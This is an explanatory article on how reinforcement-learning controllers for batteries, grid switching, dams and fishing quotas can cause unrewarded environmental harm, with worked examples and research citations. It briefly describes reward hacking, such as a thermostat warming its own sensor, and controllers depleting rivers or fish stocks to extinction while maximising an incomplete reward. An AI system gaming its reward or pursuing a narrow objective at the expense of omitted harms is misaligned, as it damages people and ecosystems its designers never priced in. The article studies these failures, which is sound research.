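# Unintended environmental side effects of reinforcement-learning control systems

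## What is a reinforcement-learning controller, and what counts as an environmental side effect?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error which actions earn it a high numerical score. A reinforcement-learning controller is a system trained this way to choose the actions for a physical process, such as the charging rate of a battery, the yearly quota of a fishery or the number of trees to fell in a stand. Engineers and ecologists have developed such controllers for power systems, fisheries and forests, so far mostly in computer simulation. The score covers whatever the designers decided to count, usually money, energy or yield. It may leave out environmental effects such as smoke from a power station, the loss of fish that seabirds eat or the loss of carbon from forest soil, so a controller can cause this harm while raising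 its score and working as intended.

### The learning loop

An ordinary thermostat follows a rule that a person wrote. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes the conventional practice, in which the target is fixed at 20 °C in winter and 24 °C in summer, and a simple feedback device adjusts the valves until the room reaches it. Reinforcement learning can tune the feedback device, replace it, or choose its target temperature.

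Once an hour, the controller receives the indoor temperature, outdoor temperature, time of day and electricity price. These readings are the *state* (strictly an *observation*, where the sensors capture only part of the state). The controller then picks an *action*, such as how much power the heat pump should draw. The room warms or cools, and the controller receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The designer might define it as minus the cost of the electricity in cents, minus 20 for every degree the room is outside the range from 20 to 22 °C. An hour that uses 60 cents of electricity and leaves the room one degree too cold then earns a reward of −80. The *policy* is the rule that maps each observation to an action, and in most recent work a neural network implements it.

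At the start of training the policy is close to random. The controller tries actions, and the learning algorithm adjusts the network to make those that led to high rewards more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues, 2021), an introduction for ecologists, puts the practice needed at thousands to millions of steps. At one decision an hour, a million decisions would take a real house 114 years, so training usually happens in a *simulator*, a program that computes what the house would do. One simulated run from a starting state to an end, perhaps a week in January, is an *episode*. After each episode the simulator resets for the next one.

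The simulator can be very simple. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give the most basic model of a heated zone as one equation:

C · dT/dt = (T_out − T)/R + Q_heating + Q_internal + Q_sun

Here T is the indoor temperature, C is the heat the zone stores per degree, and R is the walls' resistance to heat flow. The first term on the right is the heat leaking through the walls. The Q terms are the heat added by the equipment, by people and appliances, and by sunshine, and no term represents a power station.

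The controller maximises a weighted sum of rewards over the whole episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step (here, one hour) later, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that spending 20 cents to heat the house early saves 28 cents when the price peaks four hours later. With γ = 0.99, the later saving counts as 28 × 0.99⁴, or 26.9 cents, so the controller learns to heat early. With γ = 0.9, it counts as 18.4 cents, so the controller learns to wait and pay the peak price. The designer chooses γ before training, and this choice affects the controller's behaviour just as the reward does.

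After training, the designers freeze the network and run it for more episodes to see how much reward it collects. In these runs they can also record *unrewarded measures*, which are quantities left out of the reward.

### Side effects and other failures

An *environmental side effect* is a change in emissions, water, species or habitat that the controller causes and that its reward omits or underweights. For example, if a thermostat learns to heat when electricity is cheapest, and a coal plant meets the extra demand, emissions rise even though the bill falls.

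*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) first set out side effects as a research problem for modern machine learning, though it credits an earlier informal discussion of "low impact agents". Its example is a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also scrape a wall or short an electrical socket, and listing every possible disruption may not be feasible. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so a system that maximises it may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage. Amodei and colleagues worried most about systems that act directly on the world, such as machines that control industrial processes, because people cannot always correct or oversee the harm.

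Amodei and colleagues also expected side effects to be harmful on average, because the present state of the world may reflect what people want and a disruption moves it away from that. This reasoning holds for a living room but is much less convincing for an overfished sea, whose condition nobody chose and which a controller could improve by accident. Researchers therefore need to measure whether a given side effect is good or bad.

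Later definitions of side effects differ in scope. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) includes any undesired effect that occurs in addition to the intended ones. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) defines them more narrowly as "immediate, undesired, unmodeled effects" and adds that even an optimal policy can produce them when the reward is incomplete. The word "immediate" suits a household robot but would exclude the decline of a fish stock over fifteen years, so the broader definition fits fisheries and forests better.

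Two other failures can look like side effects to an outside observer. The first is damage during exploration. A half-trained thermostat might switch the heating off on a freezing night to find out what happens, and the pipes would burst. This does no harm in a simulator, but it is a reason not to train in a real house. The second is underperformance, where the learning algorithm never finds a good policy for the reward it has. A thermostat that heats an empty house all weekend wastes electricity and causes emissions, but it also earns a poor reward, and more or better training would fix it.

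Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, offer a test that separates these cases. Imagine an oracle that hands over the best possible policy for the reward as written. Any harm that would still occur comes from the reward. Burst pipes during training and the heated empty house both disappear under the oracle. The coal plant's extra smoke stays, and better training may well make it worse. (Amodei and colleagues keep one more problem apart, *reward hacking*, in which the system finds a loophole in the reward itself. A thermostat that learned to warm its own sensor would be an example.)

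The optimal policy is known only in textbook cases. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues trained a controller on one such case, a simulated fishery simple enough that mathematicians had already worked out the best policy. Over 100 simulated runs, the controller's total reward was indistinguishable from the optimum, but it kept the fish stock slightly larger than the optimal policy would. Policies with practically the same reward can therefore leave different amounts of fish in the water, and nothing in the reward guaranteed that the difference would favour the fish. Their second problem, an ecosystem close to a tipping point, has no proven optimum, and they suspected from kinks in the learned policy that it fell short of the best. If a controller did harm in a case like that, the cause could be the reward or the training, and a single result would not show which.

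Simulators can leave things out just as rewards can, because, as Saisubramanian and colleagues point out, people build both and bring the same blind spots. The *system boundary* separates what the reward and simulator include from what they omit. If the simulator includes the power station and only the reward ignores it, an evaluator can still record the emissions as an unrewarded measure, but if the simulator omits the station, no test inside it will show them.

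Saisubramanian and colleagues sort side effects by several properties, including whether they are reversible, whether they are avoidable, and whether they stop the system from completing its task. A scratched wall can be repainted, but a lost wildlife population may never return. When an effect is unavoidable, someone has to decide how much of the task to give up. Effects that don't stop the system from completing its task are typically the hardest to spot at the design stage, and most environmental damage is of this kind. For example, a controller can keep a house warm and the bill low while causing emissions from a chimney thirty kilometres away.

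### Why an incomplete reward can do harm

The argument so far rests on examples. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalized it in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Their model describes the world by L attributes, and the true value to people rises whenever any attribute rises. A shared constraint, such as a budget or a limited stock of resources, ties the attributes together, and each attribute has a minimum value. The designer can include only J < L of the attributes in the reward. The system then increases that reward step by step until it can go no higher, or indefinitely if the reward has no upper limit.

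Their first theorem is that if this process stops, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, lowering it a little would relax the constraint, and the system could use the slack to raise a rewarded attribute. That would increase the reward, so the process could not have stopped.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that reaching the floor need not be a disaster, and their second theorem gives the conditions under which it is one. Suppose that the feasible states that reach a given level of true value, however low, form a compact set, which loosely means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then the process ends at or below that level, whichever attributes the designer rewarded, provided that some omitted attribute has a low enough floor. Without compactness, this guarantee fails.

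In a hypothetical example, a manager has 10 units of water, sends a of them through a turbine and leaves b in the river. The water's true value is √a + √b, so the first unit in either place is worth more than the tenth, but the reward counts only √a.

| Turbine, a | River, b | Reward, √a | True value, √a + √b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
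| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Moving a from 5 to 10 raises the reward from 2.24 to 3.16, while true value falls from 4.47 to 3.16. A controller that starts at a = 1 does good at first, because the turbine is short of water, and anyone who checked on it at a = 5 would see reward and true value rising together. Most of the damage comes from the last unit of water, which adds 0.16 to the reward and takes 0.84 from true value. A weaker optimiser that stopped at a = 9 would get 95% of the maximum reward and do a little over a third of the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in a content recommender whose reward includes two of four valued attributes. True value rose, levelled off and then fell, and it ended up negative whichever two the reward included.

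How much of this carries over to a grid or a forest depends on the assumptions, some of which are strong. The most important is the shared constraint, under which a loss in any omitted attribute always makes room for a gain in a rewarded one. This often holds, since water diverted through a turbine is not in the river. But a thermostat that stops heating an empty house cuts both the bill and the emissions, and in that case an incomplete reward does no harm and even some good. The first question about any particular controller is therefore whether the attributes its reward includes compete with those it omits.

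The model also assumes that the system optimises to the limit, under a fixed reward and with no human intervention. A real heat pump has a maximum power and a fishing fleet has only so many boats, so a controller may reach its physical limits long before the omitted attribute falls to its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that outcomes improve if people revise the reward often enough, or if the system holds the omitted attributes constant, which is roughly the aim of an *impact penalty* (a general term in the reward that discourages changing the surroundings). The size of the loss also depends on the attribute's minimum. In the table the minimum is zero, which caps the loss at 1.31. For a fish population it is extinction, which the formula counts as a finite loss even though it is permanent. Finally, the model leaves out seasons, regrowth and learning. The theorems establish the direction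 of the effect, but estimating its size in a real system requires simulations and field measurements.

### An old problem, and what learning adds

That argument does not depend on neural networks or computers. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the problem to employment and commerce, where no contract covers every situation and people can follow the letter of a bad one. The paper urges researchers to treat a misspecified reward as a fundamental problem and not merely as poor engineering. But people, unlike a trained policy, also consider what their community regards as wrong, even when the contract does not mention it. For example, a fisheries officer whose only formal target is tonnage can still be troubled by seabird deaths.

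Older mathematical methods do not have that safeguard either. The textbook fishery problem, which dates from the 1970s, is to find the quotas that maximise the discounted total catch. The exact solution is to leave the stock alone below a target size and harvest any excess above it. The problem does not include predators, so even an exact solution leaves them out, as a learned one would. People can also do damage without an optimiser. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues studied Argentine hake between 1986 and 2014, when the stock fell markedly but catches fell only slowly. Their trained controller would have set considerably lower quotas each year and eventually closed the fishery. The comparison is hypothetical, and they note that nobody can know whether the stock would have recovered.

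Reinforcement learning increases the number of policies under consideration. Fisheries scientists usually work by management strategy evaluation, in which they write down a handful of candidate rules, simulate each one and compare the results. Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2024), in *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design*, object that this method can never find a rule that nobody thought to include. Their simulations of walleye, a freshwater fish, in Alberta support the objection, since letting an algorithm search more widely produced considerable gains. But the short list probably also kept out rules that an experienced biologist would consider reckless, even though nobody designed it to do so. An algorithm that generates and tests its own rules lacks this check and will keep any rule that scores well, including one that does so by harming something outside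 the system boundary.

The other change is that the controller is harder to interpret. The precautionary rule that Montealegre-Mora and colleagues used for comparison, based on Canadian government guidance, allows no fishing below one stock size, raises the fishing rate steadily up to a second, and holds it constant beyond that. Anyone can read its three numbers and argue about them. A neural network has far more parameters, and none of them means anything on its own. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues could still plot their fishery policy as a curve because it had one input and one output, which would not have been possible with twenty inputs. The plot showed that the policy's quotas were furthest from the optimum at large stock sizes, which the training runs had rarely reached.

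### How widely such controllers are used

Reinforcement learning still has little real-world use in any of the three sectors. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) lists research on voltage regulation, frequency control, demand response and energy storage, but *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes deployment on real power systems as limited, partly because the standard algorithms give no hard guarantee against a catastrophic action. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, presents machine learning as support for human operators. Smaller installations have gone further. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) cites real trials in building climate control and industrial batteries,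 but very few in industrial energy systems. In Alberta, managers still set the walleye catch on roughly 30 lakes from autumn net surveys. Forestry is at the earliest stage. *BoreaRL* (2025) is a simulated benchmark, *Advancing Forest Fire Prevention* (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning could place firebreaks at all, and *Towards Reinforcement Learning Based Log Loading Automation* (Kurinov, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2025) calls its controller a possible stepping stone towards application. These examples all come from published work, and a company that runs such a controller on its own batteries does not have to publish anything.

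## How can a controller on the power grid raise emissions or harm rivers and wildlife?

A grid battery burns no fuel, so it can affect emissions only by changing how much power stations run. Designers can leave those stations out of both the reward and the simulator without noticing the omission. The same is true for a controller that reroutes power between lines. A dam affects its river directly, but its controller's reward may still include only electricity or drinking water.

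### Batteries that buy cheap and sell dear

A battery's owner can earn money by charging when electricity is cheap and discharging when it is dear, a trade known as *arbitrage*. Wang and Zhang (2017), in *Energy Storage Arbitrage in Real-Time Markets via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller to do this in simulation. At each step it observes the current price and the energy left in the battery, and then charges at full rate, discharges at full rate or does nothing. The obvious reward is the cash flow, where p is the price and C and D are the amounts charged or discharged:

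- charging: −p × C
- doing nothing: 0
- discharging: p × D

This reward worked badly. Charging always brought an immediate penalty, so the controller traded too cautiously, and on recorded New England prices it made no profit. Wang and Zhang then replaced the price with its distance from a running average, p̄:

- charging: (p̄ − p) × C
- doing nothing: 0
- discharging: (p − p̄) × D

If the average price is 40 dollars per megawatt-hour (MWh), the controller earns 10 points as soon as it buys one MWh at 30 dollars, and another 20 when it sells it at 60. With this reward, a simulated 8 MWh battery made 28,027 dollars, compared with 5,845 dollars under an older trading rule.

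Both rewards contain only prices and quantities. They omit the battery's energy losses, which affect emissions, although the profit formula in the same paper includes them. Wang and Zhang also assume that the battery is too small to affect prices, so their simulator only needs to replay a list of prices. It doesn't model any power stations that could burn more coal when the battery charges. Emissions are therefore missing from both the simulator and the reward.

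Later rewards add costs that fall on the battery's owner. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning-Based Energy Arbitrage Strategies in Imbalance Settlement Mechanism* (Karimi Madahi, Claessens and Develder, 2024) simulates trading at the prices that Belgium's grid operator charges firms for deviating from their schedules. Its reward is minus the charging power times the price, and a limit on daily charging cycles protects the battery from wear. *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues, 2025), a collection of simulated test problems, rewards a battery for trading income minus the cost of wear. A limit on cycles also caps the harm a battery can do in a day, but it restricts charging on wind power as much as charging on coal power.

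### Marginal emissions, and a trade that does harm

Whether a trade raises emissions depends on which power station responds to it. A grid's *average emissions* are its total emissions in an hour divided by the electricity it produced in that hour. *Emission-Aware Operation of Electrical Energy Storage Systems* (2025) defines *marginal emissions* as the change in emissions across the whole system when demand rises by a small amount. In the simplest case, according to *Are EVs Cleaner Than We Think?* (2025), this equals the emission rate of the plant with spare capacity that meets the extra demand.

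Average and marginal emissions can differ widely. Suppose wind supplies 80% of the power in some hour and a coal plant that emits 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per MWh supplies the rest. Average emissions are 0.18 tonnes per MWh. But the turbines are already producing all they can, so one more MWh would come from coal, and marginal emissions are 0.9 tonnes per MWh, five times the average.

*Catalyzing System-level Decarbonization* (2025) gives the footprint of a battery without losses as the energy it releases, multiplied by the marginal rate when it charged minus the marginal rate when it discharged. A real battery has to buy more than it sells. At 85% efficiency it buys 1/0.85, or 1.18 MWh, for every MWh it sells, so for each MWh sold:

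profit = selling price − buying price / 0.85

change in emissions = marginal rate when charging / 0.85 − marginal rate when discharging

A hypothetical battery charges at night on coal power, which costs 30 dollars and emits 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per MWh. In the evening it replaces gas power, which costs 60 dollars and emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh. If the battery loses 15% of the energy it stores, each MWh sold earns 60 − 35.3 = 24.7 dollars and adds 1.06 − 0.40 = 0.66 tonnes of CO2. Without losses it would add 0.50 tonnes, so about a quarter of the increase comes from the losses and the rest from replacing gas with coal.

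If prices reflect what the plants cost to run, the 24.7 dollars are a real saving, and the trade does net harm only if a tonne of CO2 does more than 24.7 / 0.66, or 37.5, dollars of damage. A carbon price of 37.5 dollars per tonne would remove the profit. Coal power would then cost 63.75 dollars per MWh and gas power 75, and after losses, charging the battery would cost 75 dollars for each MWh it sold at 75. With a higher carbon price, a controller trained only on profit would learn not to make the trade.

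The battery lowers emissions instead of raising them when it charges on wind power that would otherwise go to waste. Grid operators order wind and solar farms to cut their output when there is too much power or too little room on the lines, a practice called *curtailment*. Charging on this surplus causes no emissions. All three rows below assume that the battery later displaces the same gas power at 60 dollars.

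| Battery charges on | Buying price per MWh | Marginal emissions when charging, t/MWh | Profit per MWh sold | Change in CO2 per MWh sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | $30 | 0.9 | $24.7 | +0.66 t |
| Gas | $40 | 0.4 | $12.9 | +0.07 t |
| Surplus wind | $0 | 0 | $60.0 | −0.40 t |

The gas row shows the effect of losses alone. Surplus wind is both the cleanest and the most profitable source, so on a grid that often has it, a controller trained on profit will tend to cut emissions without being told to. Where coal is cheaper than gas and surplus wind is rare, the same controller will raise emissions. Only the prices in its reward and training differ between the two grids.

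Charging in a windy hour doesn't guarantee lower emissions. In the hour with 80% wind, a coal plant met the extra demand. A designer who judged the battery by average emissions would calculate a cut of 0.19 tonnes for each MWh sold (0.18/0.85 − 0.40), when emissions rose by 0.66 tonnes. Other batteries can also delay the emissions. *Are EVs Cleaner Than We Think?* considers extra demand that leaves another battery with less charge, so the emissions occur hours later, when a power station replaces the missing energy.

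Training affects the size of the harm. In the coal case, each dollar of profit comes with about 27 kg of CO2, so a controller that learns to find more of these trades than a simple rule also causes more emissions.

### What storage has done to emissions

The field measurements come from batteries run by conventional or undisclosed software. They show how following prices affects emissions, but not how much a learned controller would change the result.

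The most recent trial took place in Texas from October to December 2025. Latitude Media's *How to use storage to reduce the grid's emissions* (2026) describes how the company Tierra Climate ran a 200 MWh battery mainly to cut emissions. The company chose the charging hours using a model, trained on past marginal emissions, that forecast how dirty the grid would be. By the company's own figures, over 90 days the battery avoided up to 1,444 tonnes of CO2 more than a simulation of the same battery run purely for profit, and gave up about 300,000 dollars of income, or roughly 208 dollars per extra tonne. If the battery sold its full charge once a day, the difference is about 0.08 tonnes per MWh, compared with 0.66 tonnes in the coal example. The trial doesn't show whether the profit-seeking version would have raised emissions or merely cut them by less.

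In California, following prices seems to have helped. WattTime, a nonprofit that publishes emissions data, examined an Amazon-backed battery there in *Measuring the Carbon Impact of Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2025). The operator had run the battery for revenue, and it had also avoided substantial CO2. WattTime says this wouldn't happen everywhere. It is more likely where there is surplus renewable power and curtailment coincides with negative prices, as in the surplus wind case. WattTime calculated that scheduling by both price and marginal emissions could have avoided up to 45% more CO2, and that one such schedule would have avoided 30% more for a 4% loss of revenue. A schedule that used hourly average emissions to minimise the company's carbon footprint on paper would have added an estimated 3,509 tonnes to the atmosphere. A well-meaning company could therefore make the mistake in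 the windy-hour example in practice. WattTime urges other states to learn from the early problems of SGIP, California's incentive programme for storage, and to have batteries follow marginal emissions directly rather than a proxy.

Batteries can also change emissions without selling much power. E&E News' *Grid batteries boosting natural gas in Texas* reports an analysis by Aurora Energy Research, which found that batteries increasingly provide the backup that gas plants used to. This lets the gas plants run more often to meet the state's growing demand. A battery paid to stand ready could therefore contribute to emissions on a day when it never discharges, and a reward based only on its own charging and discharging would not account for those emissions.

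Simulations of whole power systems give different results depending on what they include. Bistline and Young, in *Emissions Impacts of Future Battery Storage Deployment on Regional Power Systems*, observe that existing studies found higher emissions after storage was added. They suggest that those studies left out investment, which matters because cheap storage changes which power stations companies build. In their model, this effect substantially influenced the outcome. A controller's simulator can't represent it because its list of prices is fixed. In *On Locational Marginal Emissions in Electricity Markets* (2026), adding storage to a simulated grid cut total emissions by over 20%, even though the paper's accounting method assigned the storage itself a slightly positive share of the carbon. An audit based only on that share would have wrongly concluded that the storage raised emissions.

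Some evidence suggests that learned trading favours clean power. In *Learning a Local Trading Strategy*, Ju and Crozier (2024) simulated a 400 MWh battery beside a solar farm, using Californian prices from 2023, and rewarded the controller only for profit. It used much more of the solar power than a buy-low, sell-high rule did, and in summer its output followed the city's demand more closely. Ju and Crozier suggest this happens because prices already reflect demand and the supply of renewable power, so a controller that learns the prices also learns, indirectly, when the grid needs energy.

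They didn't calculate emissions. Solar power that doesn't go into the battery goes to the grid, where it also displaces other generation, so the benefit depends on the difference in marginal emissions between the hours when the battery charges and discharges. The controller was also unreliable. In a summer test without solar panels, it lost an average of $19,000 at one site, meaning it bought power, wasted part of it in losses and got nothing in return. This is underperformance rather than a side effect, since it is bad for the owner as well as the air.

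### Controllers that switch lines, redispatch plants and curtail renewables

A power line overheats if it carries too much power. Grid operators have three main ways to relieve it. They can reroute power by switching lines or reconnecting them inside a substation, *redispatch* by telling one power station to produce less and another to produce more, or curtail the output of wind and solar farms. Much of the research on learned controllers for this job uses Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that the French grid operator RTE started in 2019. The controllers run a simulated grid, making one decision every five minutes, and try to avoid a blackout.

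The organisers rank the entrants with a fixed score, but, as *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) explains, entrants are free to design the reward their controller trains on. In the 2020 competitions, switching was cheap and changing production was expensive. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Think Twice, Act Once*, list the costs in one of the 2020 contests as line losses, redispatch and outages. The 2022 edition had an explicitly environmental purpose. Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality*, built it to test whether controllers could run the nearly carbon-free grid that France might have in 2050. Its score has three parts:

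- the energy lost as heat in the lines, multiplied by the electricity price
- the cost of the controller's actions, including changes in production and a fixed charge for each MWh through the batteries
- the cost of a blackout, which is the demand left unserved multiplied by the price

The score does not include emissions. Instead, the organisers penalised fossil plants when they wrote the scenarios, until these plants supplied less than 3% of the electricity. This makes the simulated grid's average emissions very low, but not necessarily its marginal emissions, which come from producing each extra unit of electricity. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes how a thermal plant in the first competition made up the difference between the power needed and what the other plants produced. If the few remaining fossil plants in the 2022 grid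 play a similar role on a windless winter evening, a controller that increases the demand for power at that moment draws the extra power from them.

A hypothetical case shows when the omission matters. Strong wind pushes 100 MWh more through a line than it can carry. The controller can curtail the wind farm and make up the difference with a plant on the far side of the line. Coal and gas prices are the same as in the battery example.

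| Action | Cost | Change in CO2 |
|---|---|---|
| Curtail wind, run the coal plant harder | $3,000 | +90 t |
| Curtail wind, run the gas plant harder | $6,000 | +40 t |
| Switch lines so that the wind power gets through | about $0 | 0 t |

A score that counts only money ranks coal above gas, although gas would cut emissions by 50 tonnes at a cost of 60 dollars a tonne. It ranks rerouting power by switching grid connections above both, and rerouting wastes no wind. A controller that reroutes power where a human operator would have curtailed a wind farm cuts emissions, even if its designers only wanted to save money. The harm therefore occurs mainly when rerouting isn't enough.

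Recent research has concentrated on switching alone. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, tested six rewards on a simulated grid of 14 substations, using a controller that searches ahead through possible moves before it acts. They judged each by how long the grid kept running, out of a possible 8,064 steps. Doing nothing kept it running for 847. Four of the results were:

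| Reward | What it counts | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 1 while the grid runs, 0 if it fails or the action is illegal | 7,937 |
| Line loading | higher when the fullest line has room and few lines are out of service | 7,485 |
| Losses | consumption divided by generation, minus 0.9 | 6,705 |
| Composite | redispatch cost and losses, overloads, spare capacity, closeness to the usual layout | 4,484 |

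None of the six rewards counts emissions. Zetto and colleagues conclude that extra terms give the search conflicting goals, and they recommend the plain survival reward. They measured success in steps survived, which favours a reward based on the same measure, but an engineer who has to prevent blackouts would reasonably take their advice. That advice is an argument against adding environmental terms to the reward. Training on several objectives at once, which a later section discusses, has to overcome the problem of conflicting goals.

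The omission probably does little damage in their setting, because a controller that can only switch lines leaves every power station's schedule almost unchanged and affects emissions mainly through line losses. Zetto and colleagues expect a real controller to change generation when switching fails, and it would then have to choose between coal and gas.

The evaluations would not reveal the problem either. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Fabrizio, Losapio and colleagues, 2025) does not penalize switching and measures only how long the grid survives. *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) reports reward, steps survived and the time each decision takes. One of its comparison controllers is based on the winner of a 2023 competition and is designed to use as much renewable energy as possible,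 but the study ran a version that can only switch lines and doesn't report how much wind or solar power any controller saved. The claim that learned switching saves renewable power is plausible for the reason in the table above. These studies could have tested it with little extra work by recording curtailed energy and estimated emissions as unrewarded measures, since the simulator already computes every generator's output at every step.

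### Hydropower, dams and rivers

A power grid can include hydropower plants, which send more water down a river when ordered to produce more electricity. A score that counts only the cost of the change would omit the effect on the river and treat the dam like a gas turbine.

A dam that sells electricity works much like a battery that rain refills, so the arbitrage results apply to it with some adjustment. Wang and Zhang prove that a storage unit too small to affect prices earns most by working at full rate or not at all, which for a dam means turbines wide open or shut. Suppose that a river brings in 10 cubic metres of water a second, the turbines can pass 40, and prices are high for six hours in the evening. The most profitable schedule releases nothing for 18 hours and 40 cubic metres a second for the other six. The river below the dam receives its usual daily volume of water, but it shrinks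 to a trickle and then rises to four times the inflow. Engineers call this *hydropeaking*. When the level falls quickly, young fish sheltering in the shallows can be stranded on gravel, and insects and eggs on the riverbed dry out. Many human operators already run dams this way, but a learned controller can follow prices more closely, which may mean more frequent changes in flow.

The effect on emissions depends on which power plants respond. Holding water back at night and releasing it in the evening works like a battery without losses. If coal fills the gap at night and the evening release displaces gas, each MWh moved adds 0.5 tonnes of CO2. If surplus wind fills the gap instead, each MWh moved saves 0.4 tonnes. A controller rewarded only for income chooses the same water schedule in both cases if prices are the same, and that schedule harms the river and its fish either way.

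In the drinking-water dam problem that Salaorni and colleagues built for *Gym4ReaL*, the controller chooses how much water to release each day. The reward favours meeting daily demand and avoiding both an overflow and an empty reservoir, and it penalises physically impossible actions and releases larger than the demand. No term represents the river, and the penalty on large releases discourages releasing enough water for fish when they need more than people do. The controller observes only the water level, past demand and the time of year, so it could not respond to a drying riverbed even if the reward penalised one. In simulation over 13 test years, it beat four simple rules and prevented overflows far better than they did. Preventing overflows protects people downstream, but it would also remove the high flows that some rivers' plants and fish need, and the benchmark does not measure this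 loss.

*Efficient Reservoir Management through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Nair and colleagues, 2020) begins with the damage that dams do to the rivers below them and the floods that poor operation can cause. Its learned policies significantly outperformed the human one in simulation. But better performance on the designers' measure is not evidence about the effect on fish unless that measure includes fish.

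*Multiobjective Hydropower Reservoir Operation Optimization with Transformer-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does include an ecological measure, alongside power generation and water supply to homes. For each reservoir and period it defines an ecological flow, meaning the flow that suits the river. It then measures how far the actual flow departs from it, using an index called the Amended Annual Proportional Flow Deviation. Too much water counts against the controller as well as too little, since excess flow can flood land and turn soil to swamp. In its usual form the index for one year is:

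√( Σ ((Q − E) / Ē)² )

Here Q is the actual flow in a month, E is the reference flow for that month, Ē is the average reference flow over the year, and the sum runs over the twelve months. The index is 0 when the flow matches the reference every month. If the reference is 10 units in every month and a dam releases 8, the index is √(12 × 0.04), or 0.69. If the dam alternates between 6 and 14 units from month to month, the index is 1.39, twice as high, even though the total flow over the year equals the reference total.

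The index cannot detect changes that disappear when flows are averaged. The hydropeaking dam releases 40 units for six hours and nothing for 18, which averages to 10, so an index computed from monthly flows gives it a perfect score of 0 even though the riverbed dries out every day. Detecting this would require hourly flows or a direct measure of how fast the water level falls.

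## How can a controller that sets fishing quotas deplete fish and the species that depend on them?

A controller that sets fishing quotas typically acts once a year. It receives an estimate of the fish population, chooses how much the boats may take, and earns a reward that is usually the weight of the catch. It can deplete the fish it manages because its reward counts future catches for less than present ones. It can also starve predators, or kill species caught in the same nets, because its reward doesn't count them. The damage from a bad quota may take decades to appear. The evidence on learned controllers comes entirely from simulation and theory.

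### Logistic growth and the two classic rules

Most fishery models start from *logistic growth*. Let X be the *stock* (the total weight of fish in the water), r the fastest rate at which it can grow, and K the largest stock that the water can support. Without fishing, the stock grows each year by

rX(1 − X/K)

A stock adds little when it is small, because it has few parents, and when it is close to K, because food runs short. Growth peaks at X = K/2, where it equals rK/4. If K is 100,000 tonnes and r is 0.3, a stock of 50,000 tonnes adds 7,500 tonnes a year, and boats could take that amount indefinitely. Fisheries scientists call this catch the *maximum sustainable yield*.

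Two simple rules aim for this yield. *Constant escapement*, the textbook solution, harvests only the excess above a target stock. The target in the example is 50,000 tonnes, so the fishery closes in any year the stock falls below that. *Constant mortality* takes the same fraction M of the stock every year, so fishing never has to stop. The stock settles where growth equals catch, at K(1 − M/r), so M = r/2 brings it to K/2.

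Constant mortality depends on a good estimate of r. If managers take 15% of the stock a year because they believe r is 0.3, but it is really 0.2, the stock settles at a quarter of K. If r is really 0.15, the stock declines to zero. *Pretty Darn Good Control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023) reports that most US fisheries use some version of constant mortality and set the quota below the calculated limit, for example at 80% of it.

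### How the discount factor sets the stock

Neither rule says anything about time, but a controller's reward does, through the discount factor γ. Suppose that fishing costs nothing and the reward is the tonnage caught. The controller leaves S tonnes in the water this year, and the question is whether it should leave one tonne more. Caught now, that tonne is worth 1. Left in the water, it is still there next year, along with the extra growth it caused, which is r(1 − 2S/K). The controller can then catch both, and discounting makes them worth γ(1 + r(1 − 2S/K)) today. The best S is the one at which the two options are worth the same:

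γ(1 + r(1 − 2S/K)) = 1

S = (K/2)(1 − (1/γ − 1)/r)

For a stock with r = 0.3, the formula gives these results:

| Discount factor γ | Stock left in the water | Yearly catch, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50K | 100% |
| 0.99 | 0.48K | 99.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.41K | 97% |
| 0.9 | 0.31K | 86% |
| 0.8 | 0.08K | 31% |
| 0.769 or less | 0 | 0 |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the controller runs the stock down from 0.5K to 0.31K. This brings in about two and a half years' worth of extra catch at once, but afterwards the boats catch 14% less every year. At γ = 0.769 (1/1.3), discounting cancels even the stock's fastest possible growth, 30% a year, so a perfectly trained controller would maximise its reward by fishing the stock to extinction. Long before learned controllers, Clark (1973) showed in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* that an owner who maximises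 profit can do best by wiping out a species that grows more slowly than money in the bank.

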